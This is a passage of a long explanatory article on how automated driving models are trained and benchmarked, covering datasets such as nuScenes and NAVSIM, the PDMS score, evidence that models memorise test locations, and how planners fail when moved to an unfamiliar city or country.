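# Automated driving beyond its training data: unfamiliar places, road conditions, drivers and human mistakes

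## How automated driving systems learn, and the conditions they are built for

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all of a vehicle's driving, including steering, braking, accelerating, signalling and keeping track of everything else on the road. Nobody has to supervise it within the limits its developer states. The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard known as J3016. It sorts driving automation into levels 0 to 5 and applies the term "automated driving system" to levels 3 to 5.

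Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. The car may steer and hold its speed, but a human supervises throughout and stays responsible. At Level 3, according to Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, the person in the seat is not driving but will need to drive if the system prompts them. Driver assistance and automated driving can share sensors, chips and even software. When the software handles something badly, a person using driver assistance is supposed to catch the error, but a robotaxi may have nobody in the driver's seat.

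Most public evidence about how these systems learn comes from research models that universities and company laboratories train on open data. Robotaxi operators publish little about their training data and internal tests.

### From sensors to steering

The conventional automated driving system is a pipeline of separate modules. When a pedestrian is standing at a kerb, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record her. Perception turns those measurements into a labelled box at a known position. Prediction estimates where she will be over the next few seconds, including some chance that she steps into the road. Planning picks a path and speed that allow for this, and control converts them into steering, throttle and brake commands. The driving policy is the part of the system that turns the perceived scene into a path or a command.

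In *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, a survey of more than 270 papers, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) say the pipeline is easy to interpret and debug but has drawbacks. Engineers tune each module to its own target, such as detection accuracy, but meeting that target may not make the car drive well. Errors also compound from one module to the next, so if the perception module misses a pedestrian, later modules can't allow for that person. The planner is often a set of hand-written rules, which can't cover everything that happens on a road.

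An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one trained network that goes from sensor data to a planned path. Because its parts train together, training to reduce errors in the final path also adjusts the layers that process the camera images. An early example, ALVINN, was a small neural network from 1988 that steered using a camera and a laser range finder. Many current models also output a map and a list of detected objects, so an end-to-end model need not be a black box. Most leave the job of following the planned path to a conventional controller.

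An automated driving system's design affects how engineers can adapt it to a new country. If they take a rule-based planner to Britain, they can change its rule about keeping right. An end-to-end model has no explicit rule to edit, so it has to learn to keep left from data or further training.

### Imitation, reward and simulation

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce what recorded human drivers did. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, give the formula for its simplest form, behaviour cloning. Given N recorded pairs of a situation s and the human's action a, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise

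L(θ) = (1/N) × Σ ℓ(π_θ(s_i), a_i)

where π_θ is the policy and ℓ measures how far its action is from the human's. This is an average over the recordings, and much follows from that. A situation that makes up one pair in 100,000 has a weight of one in 100,000. A situation that nobody recorded has no weight at all, and whatever the model does there is a by-product of what it learned elsewhere.

In reinforcement learning, the policy learns by trial and error. A reward function scores the results of its actions, favouring progress and penalising collisions, and training makes the better-scoring actions more likely. Because the policy has to try bad actions too, nearly all of this happens in simulation. Chen and colleagues knew of no end-to-end driving model trained by reinforcement learning alone that could compete with imitation. That comparison is now dated, because the two methods are mostly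 used in sequence. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage in which imitation builds basic competence and a second in which rewards, comparisons between good and bad manoeuvres, or a stronger teacher model refine it. The policy still depends heavily on the recordings after the second stage, because refinement usually keeps it close to its imitated starting point and cannot improve a manoeuvre it never tries.

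A simulator supplies the road, the traffic and sometimes the sensor readings. CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator, draws its scenes with computer graphics, while others rebuild real scenes from recordings. The other cars in a simulator often follow a short formula such as the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's acceleration from its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and a desired gap. Alternatively, they replay the recorded movements of real cars.

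### Operating conditions and distribution shift

The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to operate. It has legal weight. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft of one of the new rules obliged manufacturers to describe this domain, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026): geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and the other road users to expect. (Separate standards set out how to write such descriptions.)

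Suppose a company develops a system in Phoenix, Arizona, where the air is dry, the roads are wide and mostly on a grid, and traffic keeps right. The company then moves the system to London, where it encounters situations that differ from the ones it trained on. This difference is called distribution shift.

Some of the shift is in how often conditions occur. Rain, roundabouts and narrow streets with cars parked on both sides were rare in Phoenix and are ordinary in London. The rest of the shift is worse because the correct action changes. Traffic keeps left in London, so a right turn crosses the oncoming lane. Drivers there must also wait for a green light whichever way they are turning, whereas in Phoenix they may usually turn right on red after stopping. More Phoenix data would help somewhat with rain, if it included wet days, but it would only strengthen the learned habit of turning right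 on red.

The operational design domain is the developer's statement of the conditions a system is built for, and it is separate from the recordings used to train the system. A developer could add London to the stated domain before recording a single street there. A system can also meet a distribution shift without leaving its domain, such as when a road crew closes a lane or a storm floods an underpass in a district it has served for years.

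### A few cities stand in for the world

Much of the research on this subject uses three public datasets. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) built the first, *nuScenes*, mainly for detecting and tracking objects. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) then made nuPlan, described in *Towards learning-based planning*, for testing planners. *NAVSIM* (2024) selects scenes from the nuPlan recordings and adds a scoring method, and it has become the default test for end-to-end models.

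| Dataset | Cities | Amount | Weather and light |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds, about 5.5 hours | rain in 19.4% of annotated frames, night in 11.6% |
| nuPlan | Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas, Singapore | 1,282 hours, 128 of them with sensor data | no night, no heavy rain |
| NAVSIM | the same four as nuPlan | about 103,000 training and 12,000 test scenes | as nuPlan |

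Together, these datasets cover four cities in two countries, and coverage within those cities is patchy. The nuScenes cars drove in two parts of Boston and three districts of Singapore. In Las Vegas, the nuPlan cars drove back and forth between hotels and casinos on known routes. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) reports that Las Vegas supplies 73.9% of NAVSIM's training scenes, while Singapore, the only one of the four cities where traffic keeps left, supplies 6.1%. It also reports that most test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene, which inflates scores.

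How people chose the recordings also matters. Karnchanachari and colleagues left out night and heavy rain because these would have degraded the automatic labelling, and they told their drivers to drive naturally and safely. NAVSIM then dropped scenes in which simply holding speed and direction would score above 80 out of 100, since these test very little. It also dropped scenes in which the human driver's path scored below 80, mainly to remove faulty labels. This second filter is sensible, but it also discards any scene in which the human really did drive badly.

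### Testing against a recording, and testing in motion

In open-loop testing, a model receives recorded sensor data and produces a plan, which the tester compares with what the human driver did. The test is easy to run and repeat, and it uses real images. But it also penalises good driving that differs from the recording. If the human merged late and the model plans to merge early, the model loses points even when both choices are safe. The car also never leaves the human's path, so the tester cannot see whether the model would recover from a small drift.

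Closed-loop testing lets the plan take effect. The simulated car moves, the model receives the new situation and plans again, and small errors can grow. The two methods can rank planners in opposite orders. Karnchanachari and colleagues compared UrbanDriver, a planner trained by imitation, with a simple rule-based planner on nuPlan, where scores run from 0 to 1. In open loop the learned planner won by 0.90 to 0.30. In closed loop, with reacting traffic, it lost by 0.67 to 0.76. (The simulated cars followed much the same formula as the rule-based planner, which may have flattered it.)

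In an experiment close to the Phoenix-to-London case, the same team trained UrbanDriver on Las Vegas alone and tested it in all four cities. Its closed-loop score with reacting traffic was 0.57 in Las Vegas, 0.50 in Boston, 0.32 in Pittsburgh and 0.18 in Singapore. The planner uses a map and a list of tracked objects, not camera images, so unfamiliar-looking streets cannot explain the drop. Karnchanachari and colleagues point to left-hand traffic, which seems to be part of the explanation. But they report no planner trained on Singapore for comparison, and some of the gap may arise because the Singapore scenes are harder.

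NAVSIM lies between the two methods. The model plans once, from real sensor data. A standard controller then drives a simplified car along that plan for four seconds, while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. This lets testers check whether the car collides with anything or leaves the road, which comparing its plan with the human driver's path does not show directly. But other road users do not react to the car, and the model cannot revise its plan. If the plan cuts in front of a cyclist, for example, the cyclist rides on as recorded. Yang and colleagues therefore class NAVSIM as open-loop testing with better measurements.

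*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for eight methods scored on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA. The two rankings agreed well, with a correlation of 0.90. Plain distance from the recorded path, checked on a partly different set of seven methods, had no significant correlation with closed-loop scores. Eight methods is a small sample, and some changed places between the two rankings. One very cautious model came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, which penalises driving too slowly.

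A second version of NAVSIM partly closes the gap. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) adds camera views rendered in advance from positions near the recorded path, so a model must also plan from places where the human driver never went.

### The PDMS score

The first version of NAVSIM grades each scene with a number called PDMS, short for Predictive Driver Model Score:

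PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × (EP + TTC) + 2 × C) / 12

Each factor lies between 0 and 1, and researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the car hits nothing, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 0 if it hits a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian. Some collisions do not count, such as being struck from behind.
- DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 1 if the car stays on the road surface and 0 if it leaves it.
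- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, divided by an estimate of how far the car could safely have got. "Ego" is the field's word for the car under test.
- TTC (time to collision) starts at 1. It falls to 0 if at any moment the car, continuing at its current speed and heading, would hit something within a set time.
- C (comfort) depends on whether acceleration, and the rate at which it changes, stay within fixed limits.

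A plan that covers 80% of the possible distance and is otherwise faultless has EP = 0.8 and every other term equal to 1. Its score is (5 × 1.8 + 2) / 12 = 0.917, which a paper would report as 91.7. If the same plan leaves the road, even if the rest of the drive is smooth, DAC becomes 0 and so does the whole score.

The benchmark result is the average over all scenes, so it doesn't show how scores vary between them. An average of 90 could mean that every scene scored 90, or that nine scenes in ten were perfect and the plan left the road in the tenth. *S2Planner* (2026) warns that the formula has to be applied to each scene before averaging. Suppose one scene is perfect and in another the plan leaves the road and makes no progress, with the other factors staying at 1. The true average is 50, but putting the averaged factors into the formula gives 39.6.

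The recorded human drivers score 94.8, so 100 is not the natural target. They lose points almost entirely on progress, which is measured against a computer planner with full knowledge of the scene. Camera-based models scored about 84 in 2024. Many of the 2026 results that Yang and colleagues list are around 90 or 91, and the best is 94.9, about the same as the human score. Differences this small are weak evidence of which model drives better.

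PDMS also has no factor for running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. A system that drove in London as it had in Phoenix would lose points only if this led to a collision, a near miss, poor progress or leaving the road surface. The second version of NAVSIM adds factors for both violations.

A high score on these benchmarks therefore doesn't show that a system can handle unfamiliar places, road conditions, road users or human mistakes. Four cities don't contain every junction layout. The nuPlan dataset excludes night and heavy rain by design, and road works and floods change streets after they have been recorded. Drivers and pedestrians in Las Vegas also have different habits of yielding and crossing from those elsewhere. The nuPlan drivers were told to drive safely, so a model that copies them has few examples of mistakes or of how drivers recover from them.

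## How driving models memorise places and score too well on tests

The cars that recorded the NAVSIM data drove the same streets many times, so most of its test scenes lie within a few metres of a training scene. The traffic changes between drives, which may be weeks apart, but the kerbs, lane lines and buildings are usually the same. The test gives the same score whether a model works out from its camera images where the road goes or recognises the place and recalls where the road went during training.

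A model can recognise a place from images alone, without satellite positioning, and NAVSIM doesn't tell it where in the city it is. Suppose a hotel sign stands just before a bend that a wall hides from view, and forty training scenes contain both the sign and the bend. A network that links the sign to the bend will make smaller errors in training than one that estimates the bend from the few metres of visible kerb. When the sign appears again in the test, the network will plan the turn in the right place, but the link won't help it on streets without that sign.

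Knowing the streets is useful for a taxi that works in one district, so engineers often supply a prepared map. They can inspect that map and correct it after the road changes, which is much harder with a layout stored in a network's weights. Memorising streets also makes test scores misleading, because researchers use those scores to measure how well a model handles roads it has not seen. All the evidence below comes from research models and public data, not from deployed robotaxis.

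### The leak in online mapping

Researchers first found this problem in online mapping, the task of drawing nearby lane lines, road edges and crossings from a car's sensors as it drives. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *StreamMapNet* that more than 84% of the locations in the nuScenes validation set, which researchers hold back for testing, also appeared in the training set. In Argoverse 2, a dataset from six American cities, the figure was 54%. The official nuScenes split was meant for object detection, where repeating a street does little harm because the cars and pedestrians on it are different each time. The road map hardly changes between visits, so a mapping model can memorise it.

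Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, then divided both datasets again so that training and test areas were separate, which is called a geographic split. They retrained existing models and scored them by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on how many map elements a model draws close to their true position. The score of MapTRv2, a leading camera-based model, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2, which covers over three times the area.

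Some of the results are hard to explain unless the models had memorised places. One model drew a side road that appeared in none of its camera images, along with a lane line hidden behind trucks and barriers. It used images from a single moment, so it could not have picked these up from earlier frames. The team also trained MapTRv2 on four times as many nuScenes frames, taken from the same drives. Its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split and by at most 0.7 on the geographic one, so the extra frames helped almost only on streets the model had seen in training.

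Still, a drop on a geographic split isn't all memory. Roads close to the training data also tend to have familiar shapes, so a distant test area is harder on two counts. Hubbertz, Han and Meisen (2026), in *Failure Modes for Deep Learning–Based Online Mapping*, separated the two effects. They picked test scenes near the training data and test scenes far from it, matched so that the road shapes in both groups were equally unlike anything in training. They then compared the errors:

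O = (M_far − M_near) / M_near

M is the median error in the shape of the lines a model draws, and O is the proportion by which that error grows when the place is unfamiliar but the road shapes are no less familiar. On the original nuScenes split, O was about 25% for the model MapTRv2 and 57% for MapQR. On Argoverse 2, it ranged from 7% to 22% across four models. Place alone therefore has a substantial effect. But MapTRv2's errors on nuScenes correlated more strongly with how unfamiliar the road shapes were (0.57) than with distance from the training data (0.38), so attributing the whole drop in performance on a geographic split to memorisation would overstate how much the models memorise.

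In *AerialFusionMapNet*, Lengerer, Pechinger and colleagues (2026) tested one trained model separately inside and outside its training area. It scored 87.2 inside and 54.0 outside. When it had to map a larger area around the car, the gap widened to 90.1 inside and 39.3 outside. Only 283 of the 6,019 test frames in the first comparison, and 202 in the second, were outside the training area. The model also receives aerial photographs, which are identical on every visit and make a place easier to recognise.

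Mapping researchers have started to change their tests. *PseudoMapTrainer* (2025) and *MapLightning* (2026) both use the geographic split that Lilja and colleagues drew up, and Lengerer and colleagues use a different geographic split as their main benchmark. Researchers in end-to-end driving were slower to change, perhaps because their benchmarks score only the planned path, and a memorised map can improve that path without anyone examining the map.

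### Splitting NAVSIM by place

Poh and colleagues applied the idea to NAVSIM in November 2026. In the first version of the benchmark, 89.6% of test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. Deleting those scenes would have left only about 1,260 of the 12,146, so the team divided all the data again. They assigned entire regions of each city to training, validation or testing, and made sure all three sets contained junctions, roundabouts and drop-off zones. The overlap fell to 0.2%, and what remains comes from a few scenes at the borders between regions. All four cities are still in the training set, so the test covers new streets in familiar cities.

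They trained four planners on each split. DiffusionDrive uses cameras and lidar, while Latent TransFuser and DrivoR use cameras only. The fourth, Ego-MLP, is a baseline that receives only data on the car's own motion, so it cannot recognise a place.

The two splits have different test scenes, so scores on them are not directly comparable. Ego-MLP even did 2.3 points better on the geographic split, presumably because the test scenes there were easier for it. So the team also scored both versions of every model on the same 7,941 scenes, none of which either version had trained on. The original split's training data often included another drive past the same spot, while the geographic split's never did.

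| Model | PDMS, original split | PDMS, geographic split | Loss | Loss where a training drive had passed | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.45 | 81.39 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.02 | 77.19 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.16 | 89.72 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.34 | 62.82 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The two training sets differ in more than location; for instance, the geographic one has about 50% more Singapore scenes. Ego-MLP's loss of 1.5 points roughly indicates how much such differences affect a model that can't recognise anything, and each of the other models lost more than twice that. The team trained DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser three times on each split from different random starting points. Both models lost points in all nine pairings of their runs across the two splits (5.4 to 6.6 points for DiffusionDrive, 2.8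 to 4.9 for Latent TransFuser). DrivoR's figure is less certain because it had only one run per split.

Most of the loss comes from scenes that score zero. Their share rose from 5.4% to 10.6% for DiffusionDrive and from 2.7% to 5.5% for DrivoR, while the average score over the remaining scenes fell by at most 1.4 points. Nearly half of DiffusionDrive's loss came from plans that left the road by more than half a metre. About half of DrivoR's loss came from plans that left the road by less than that, and the scoring rule exaggerates this loss a little because any exit sets the score to zero. On one narrow road in Pittsburgh, the geographic-split versions of DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser planned a path a few decimetres further left than the original-split versions and scored 0 instead of 98.

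### Why the gap looks like memory

Models trained on the original split did better mainly near places covered by their training drives, which suggests that they had memorised those places rather than learned to drive better in general. Poh and colleagues sorted the 7,941 scenes by whether an original-split training drive had passed within five metres in the same direction. DiffusionDrive's gap was 6.9 points in the 6,769 scenes where one had, and 0.7 points, within the margin of error of zero, in the other 1,172. DrivoR shows the same pattern. For all three models with sensors, the gap was largest where a training drive had passed within two metres and was indistinguishable from zero beyond five.

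Latent TransFuser is the exception, because its geographic-split version scored 2.8 points higher than the other version away from the training drives. Nearly all of the difference comes from about ten Singapore drives by one vehicle. The extra Singapore data in the geographic training set may be the cause, but a direct test was inconclusive.

Differences between cities mostly don't explain the larger gap at visited places, although 739 of the 1,172 unvisited scenes are in Singapore. Within Pittsburgh alone, DiffusionDrive's gap was 16.1 points at visited places and 2.7 at unvisited ones, and it was also clearly larger at visited places in Singapore and Boston. DrivoR's gap was also larger at visited places in Singapore and Pittsburgh, but its Boston results are inconclusive. Las Vegas has only 41 unvisited scenes, too few to draw a conclusion.

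The original-split DiffusionDrive scored about 7 points higher than the geographic-split version on scenes that only the original-split version had trained on. The gap was almost the same at places the original-split version had seen in training only on other drives. Having seen the place therefore helped nearly as much as having seen the test scene itself.

#### Roads that no camera can see

DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser also draw a map of their surroundings, about 65% of which lies outside the camera images or behind something. Both models use input from the current moment only. Poh and colleagues measured how well the drawn road matched the true one by dividing the area where the two overlap by the total area they cover together, so that 1 is a perfect match. DiffusionDrive scored 0.66 on visible road and 0.65 on hidden road with the original split, and 0.54 and 0.48 with the geographic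 split. Some hidden road is easy to guess because a straight road usually continues, which is presumably why the two geographic-split scores aren't further apart. Guessing should still be less accurate than seeing, but the original-split model drew hidden road almost as accurately as visible road, and it drew hidden lane centre lines slightly better than visible ones.

One scene shows this memorisation more clearly than the averages do. The cameras show a patch of drivable ground that the official map leaves out. The geographic-split models drew the patch, but the original-split models left it out, reproducing the training labels for that spot despite what the current images showed. This raised the original-split models' map accuracy here, but on a street whose layout had changed since training, the same behaviour would produce an outdated map.

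The models also reproduce memorised routes in their plans. At a wide Boston junction with no lane markings, every training drive had taken the same path across. Both models trained on the original split followed that path and scored 90. When trained on the geographic split, Latent TransFuser turned right and drove off the road, while DiffusionDrive drifted left and scored 84.

Training a model to draw maps also trains it to store them, which could explain the gap, so the team retrained both models without that objective. DiffusionDrive's gap stayed about the same, at 5.5 points instead of 5.6. Latent TransFuser's grew from 3.5 to 5.8, mainly because its geographic-split version got worse. These are single runs, so the second change is less certain than the first. DrivoR has no map-drawing objective and still lost 3.4 points. Imitating the recorded paths, or learning to predict their scores,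 seems to be enough to make a model store places.

#### The same test on nuScenes

SparseDrive is an end-to-end model that detects objects, draws a map and plans a path. When Poh and colleagues trained and tested it on a geographic split of nuScenes instead of the original split, its mapping accuracy fell by 59%, from 55.1 to 22.3. Its average collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.79%, and the average distance between its planned path and the human driver's rose from 0.61 to 0.76 metres. In one Singapore scene, the version trained on the original split drew a drop-off zone before the zone came into view, while the version trained on the geographic split drew a straight road.

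The nuScenes result is weaker evidence of memorisation than the NAVSIM one. The team reports no comparison on shared scenes, so the geographic test set may just be harder. SparseDrive's object detection score also fell, from 0.418 to 0.328, which memorised road layouts don't readily explain, because the cars and pedestrians in a test scene are mostly not the ones from training.

#### What happens to the rankings

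The four planners ranked in the same order on both NAVSIM splits, but the gaps between them changed. DiffusionDrive's lead over Latent TransFuser shrank from 6.4 points to 4.2, and DrivoR's lead over DiffusionDrive grew from 5.7 to 8.3. Many recent models are only a point or two apart, so one could outrank another by memorising the test streets better, and the published scores would not show this.

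DrivoR also scored 89.72 on streets that were not in its training data, so it does much more than repeat memorised routes. Memorisation inflates these scores by a few points, at least when the comparison is with new streets in cities the model was trained on.

### The Pittsburgh experiment

Three months before that work, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) reached a different conclusion about memorised locations in *Driving on Memory*. They mainly asked how much a driving score depends on seeing the current traffic. They ran DrivoR's image encoder over the training recordings and stored each result with the position and heading at which it was recorded. At test time they replaced the camera images with up to ten stored results from within 20 metres, so the planner received only these and the car's own motion. The stored results all came from other drives, some recorded weeks before the test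 scene and some weeks after.

This planner used memories instead of cameras, so it had no live view of cars, pedestrians or traffic lights, yet it scored 91.1 on NAVSIM. DrivoR scores 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor memories. The planner scored well partly because it drove slowly where traffic is usually dense. The car's motion also provided clues about the scene. If the recorded driver was already braking for a red light, the planner could keep braking until the test ended after four seconds. On Bench2Drive, where the routes are longer and start from a standstill, the same method scored 34.7, compared with 61.0 with cameras.

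Knowledge of a place raises NAVSIM scores considerably, so a model could gain a lot by memorising places. This doesn't show that ordinary camera-based models do so, because Löwens and colleagues supplied that knowledge at test time. A model with cameras might get the same information by looking at the road. To test whether DrivoR relied on memorised places, they removed every Pittsburgh scene from its training data and tested it on Pittsburgh. Its score rose slightly, though it should have fallen sharply if it had depended mainly on remembered streets. They did the same with two simulated towns in Bench2Drive, where the driving score barely changed (61.0 with the towns in training, 61.2 without). They concluded that memorised geography was unlikely to be the main explanation for DrivoR's performance.

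Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh experiment with other models and only recorded scenes, and the scores fell a long way.

| Test on Pittsburgh scenes | Model | Trained with Pittsburgh | Trained without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Löwens and colleagues: NAVSIM version 2, recorded and re-rendered scenes | DrivoR | 39.0 | 42.7 |
| Poh and colleagues: NAVSIM version 1, recorded scenes | DiffusionDrive | 85.8 | 75.0 |
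| | Latent TransFuser | 79.4 | 68.8 |
| | Ego-MLP | 55.4 | 52.1 |
| Poh and colleagues: NAVSIM version 2, recorded scenes only | DiffusionDrive | 68.3 | 48.9 |
| | Latent TransFuser | 62.3 | 46.4 |
| | Ego-MLP | 38.1 | 35.2 |

Removing Pittsburgh from training lowered each model's score by less than a point on the version 1 scenes from the other three cities, so the damage was specific to Pittsburgh. Memory of particular streets does not explain all of it, because Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points on version 1 and cannot recognise anything. A model that has never trained in Pittsburgh also lacks practice with the city's road shapes and ways of driving. The geographic split tests memory more cleanly because it keeps all four cities in training.

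#### Why the two results might differ

The teams used different models, and DrivoR may rely on memory less than the others do, but it still relies on it. In the geographic-split comparison, DrivoR lost 9.1 points at Pittsburgh places that a training drive in the original split had passed. At places that no such drive had passed, it lost 1.4 points, a statistically unclear difference.

The scenes also differ. In NAVSIM version 2, the model first plans from a real recorded image, then from rendered views that Cao and colleagues added as a second stage. These views lie around the point the human driver reached four seconds later, up to two metres to either side. The score gives most weight to the views closest to where the model's first plan ended. A remembered path may be less useful from a displaced starting point, or the rendered images may lack the details a model uses to recognise a street.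 Both explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them.

The final score for a scene is the first-stage score multiplied by the second-stage score, so a drop in one stage could be offset by a gain in the other. For example, a scene gets 0.42 whether it scores 0.7 and then 0.6 or 0.6 and then 0.7. Löwens and colleagues give only the combined score for Pittsburgh, which doesn't show whether DrivoR did worse on the recorded images and made up for it on the rendered ones. The other cars also react to the test car in Löwens and colleagues' version, whereas Poh and colleagues had them repeat their recorded movements.

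The 3.7-point rise may be partly due to chance. The version 2 test has 174 recorded Pittsburgh scenes from only 19 drives, and Löwens and colleagues published no margin of error for their two scores. The rise is therefore weak evidence that leaving out Pittsburgh helped, though it makes a drop of 15 or 20 points, like those of the other models on the recorded scenes, seem unlikely. The two teams also disagree about how much of the training set remained. Löwens and colleagues say about 80%, while the scene counts of Poh and colleagues work out at 91%.

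Nobody has published results for DrivoR on recorded Pittsburgh scenes after training without the city, or for Latent TransFuser on the re-rendered scenes. DiffusionDrive can't run on the re-rendered scenes because they have no lidar data. Running DrivoR several times with and without Pittsburgh in the training data, and reporting the two stages separately, would settle most of the disagreement. Extending the geographic split to version 2 would take more work because each new test scene takes one to two hours to reconstruct.

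Poh and colleagues ran no closed-loop tests, so their work does not address the Bench2Drive result either. DrivoR completed only about a quarter of the routes in the two held-out towns, whether or not it had trained there, so its other weaknesses may have masked any benefit from knowing the streets. There is good evidence that these planners use remembered places when making single plans from recorded images, but it is not yet known whether the memory still helps once a car has drifted off the recorded path.

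## What fails when a driving model meets an unfamiliar city or country

Two NAVSIM planners scored more than ten points lower in Pittsburgh when researchers left that city out of the training data, even though both had trained in three other cities. In other experiments, researchers train a model in a single city or region and test it elsewhere without giving it any local data, which they call zero-shot transfer. A transferred model may classify a minibus as a car, get the shape of a junction wrong, or detect everything correctly and still drive on the wrong side of the road. The evidence comes from research models and public data, and much of it concerns Boston and Singapore because the nuScenes cars recorded both cities with the same sensors.

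### Unfamiliar vehicles

*Classification Drives Geographic Bias in Street Scene Segmentation* (Nair, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on 11,300 images from six continents. The models had been trained on street images from Germany and neighbouring countries, and had to outline each person and vehicle and name its class. An object's score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the drawn outline overlaps the true one, but is 0 if the class is wrong.

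One of the four models scored only slightly lower on cars in Africa (0.71) than in Europe (0.75), but its score on buses fell from 0.43 in Europe to 0.17 in Africa. Minibuses are common in Africa, and the model often labelled them as cars. It also mistook thin-wheeled motorcycles in Africa and Asia for bicycles. When the team counted cars, buses and trucks as one class, the bus score rose to 0.52 in Africa and 0.54 in Europe. The model therefore outlined African buses about as well as European ones but mislabelled them. Across the affected classes, mislabelling alone explained 10% to 90% of the regional gap in outlining scores.

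Part of this gap comes from differences in labelling, since a European annotator would probably have called the same minibus a car. A planner should avoid a minibus whatever its label. But a prediction module that treats it as a car may not allow for passengers stepping out into the road, and one that mistakes a motorcycle for a bicycle may underestimate how soon the motorcycle will arrive.

Merging classes helps only if the new object resembles something in the training data. An auto-rickshaw has no close equivalent in most European street images, and on many Indian roads auto-rickshaws share the lanes with handcarts, cattle and pedestrians. Datasets such as DriveIndia record this mixed traffic. Training and testing a detector on such a dataset shows how hard the traffic is to recognise, but researchers would have to test a model trained elsewhere on the same images to learn how much worse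 it performs on Indian roads.

*Urban State Representation for Autonomous Mobility* (2026), a survey, reports that detectors still lose substantial accuracy when moved from one country to another, partly because objects differ in size and scenes differ in layout. It also cites sensor differences, but these come from switching datasets and would affect accuracy even within one country.

### Appearance and road layout

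A new city changes both how streets look and how they are laid out. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) partly separated the two in an experiment in *CityGen*. For their benchmark, CityTransfer-Bench, they trained models on the Singapore half of nuScenes and tested them in Boston. For comparison, they also trained the same models on both cities.

| Test in Boston | Trained on both cities | Trained on Singapore only | Change |
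|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection (mean average precision) | 16.45 | 10.18 | −38% |
| Top-down map of the scene (overlap, %) | 76.01 | 43.47 | −43% |
| Planned path: average error | 0.871 m | 1.045 m | +20% |
| Planned path: collisions | 0.373% | 0.442% | +18% |

Perception got much worse and planning only a little worse, but a different model did each task, so the table cannot show how perception errors affect planning within one system. The planning model also receives data on the car's own motion, which is often enough to predict the next three seconds fairly well without any view of the street. The comparison also favours the models trained on both cities, because they had more than twice as much data and some of it probably came from the test streets, which a mapping model can memorise.

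The team then used an image generator to redraw Singapore scenes in the style of Boston, keeping the lane lines and vehicles in place. Pretraining on these images raised the detection score to 13.06 and the map score to 50.84. Pretraining on scenes redrawn from descriptions of Singapore also raised the scores, to 11.24 and 46.12, so some of the gain came from having extra images. The Boston style therefore recovered about 29% of the lost detection accuracy and 15% of the lost map accuracy. These figures are probably too low, since the generated images are imperfect. Even so, much of the loss in mapping seems to come from unfamiliar road layouts or a shortage of data.

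The same pretraining cut the collision rate to 0.350%, below the rate for the model trained on both cities. Differences of this size may be mostly noise.

### From Boston to Singapore and back

*Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues, 2026) found a far larger failure in planning. The researchers trained LAW, an end-to-end model that plans three seconds ahead from camera images, on about two hours of nuScenes driving in Boston. Its planned path was on average 0.60 metres from the human driver's on other Boston drives and 5.86 metres away in Singapore. The share of planned paths that would have hit something rose from 0.32% to 6.19%.

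The team summarises each transfer with a ratio:

R = E_away / E_home

When a driving model moved from Boston to Singapore, its average path error rose by a factor of 9.77 and its collision rate by a factor of 19.34. From Singapore to Boston, the path error rose only from 0.87 to 1.11 metres, a factor of 1.28, and the collision rate from 0.58% to 0.62%.

Naeinian and colleagues point to driving side as a likely cause, since traffic keeps right in Boston and left in Singapore. But both transfers switch sides, so this alone can't explain why one was so much worse. The ratio also mixes the effect of moving with the difficulty of the test city. Comparing both models in the same city avoids this. In Singapore, the Boston-trained model's path error was 6.7 times the Singapore-trained model's. In Boston, the Singapore-trained model's error was 1.9 times the Boston-trained model's. The asymmetry is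 still large, but smaller than 9.77 against 1.28.

In Singapore, the Boston-trained model was off by 3.55 metres, about the width of a lane, after only one second. A car drifting towards the wrong side of the road would rarely move that far sideways in a second, so the model was probably choosing a very wrong speed or planning paths that had little to do with the scene.

Another model's error rose much less between Boston and Singapore. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation*, trained SparseDrive only on Boston. Its path error was 0.61 metres there and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three Singapore districts. The tenfold increase therefore depends on the model as well as on the two cities.

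### How a ratio can flatter a weak model

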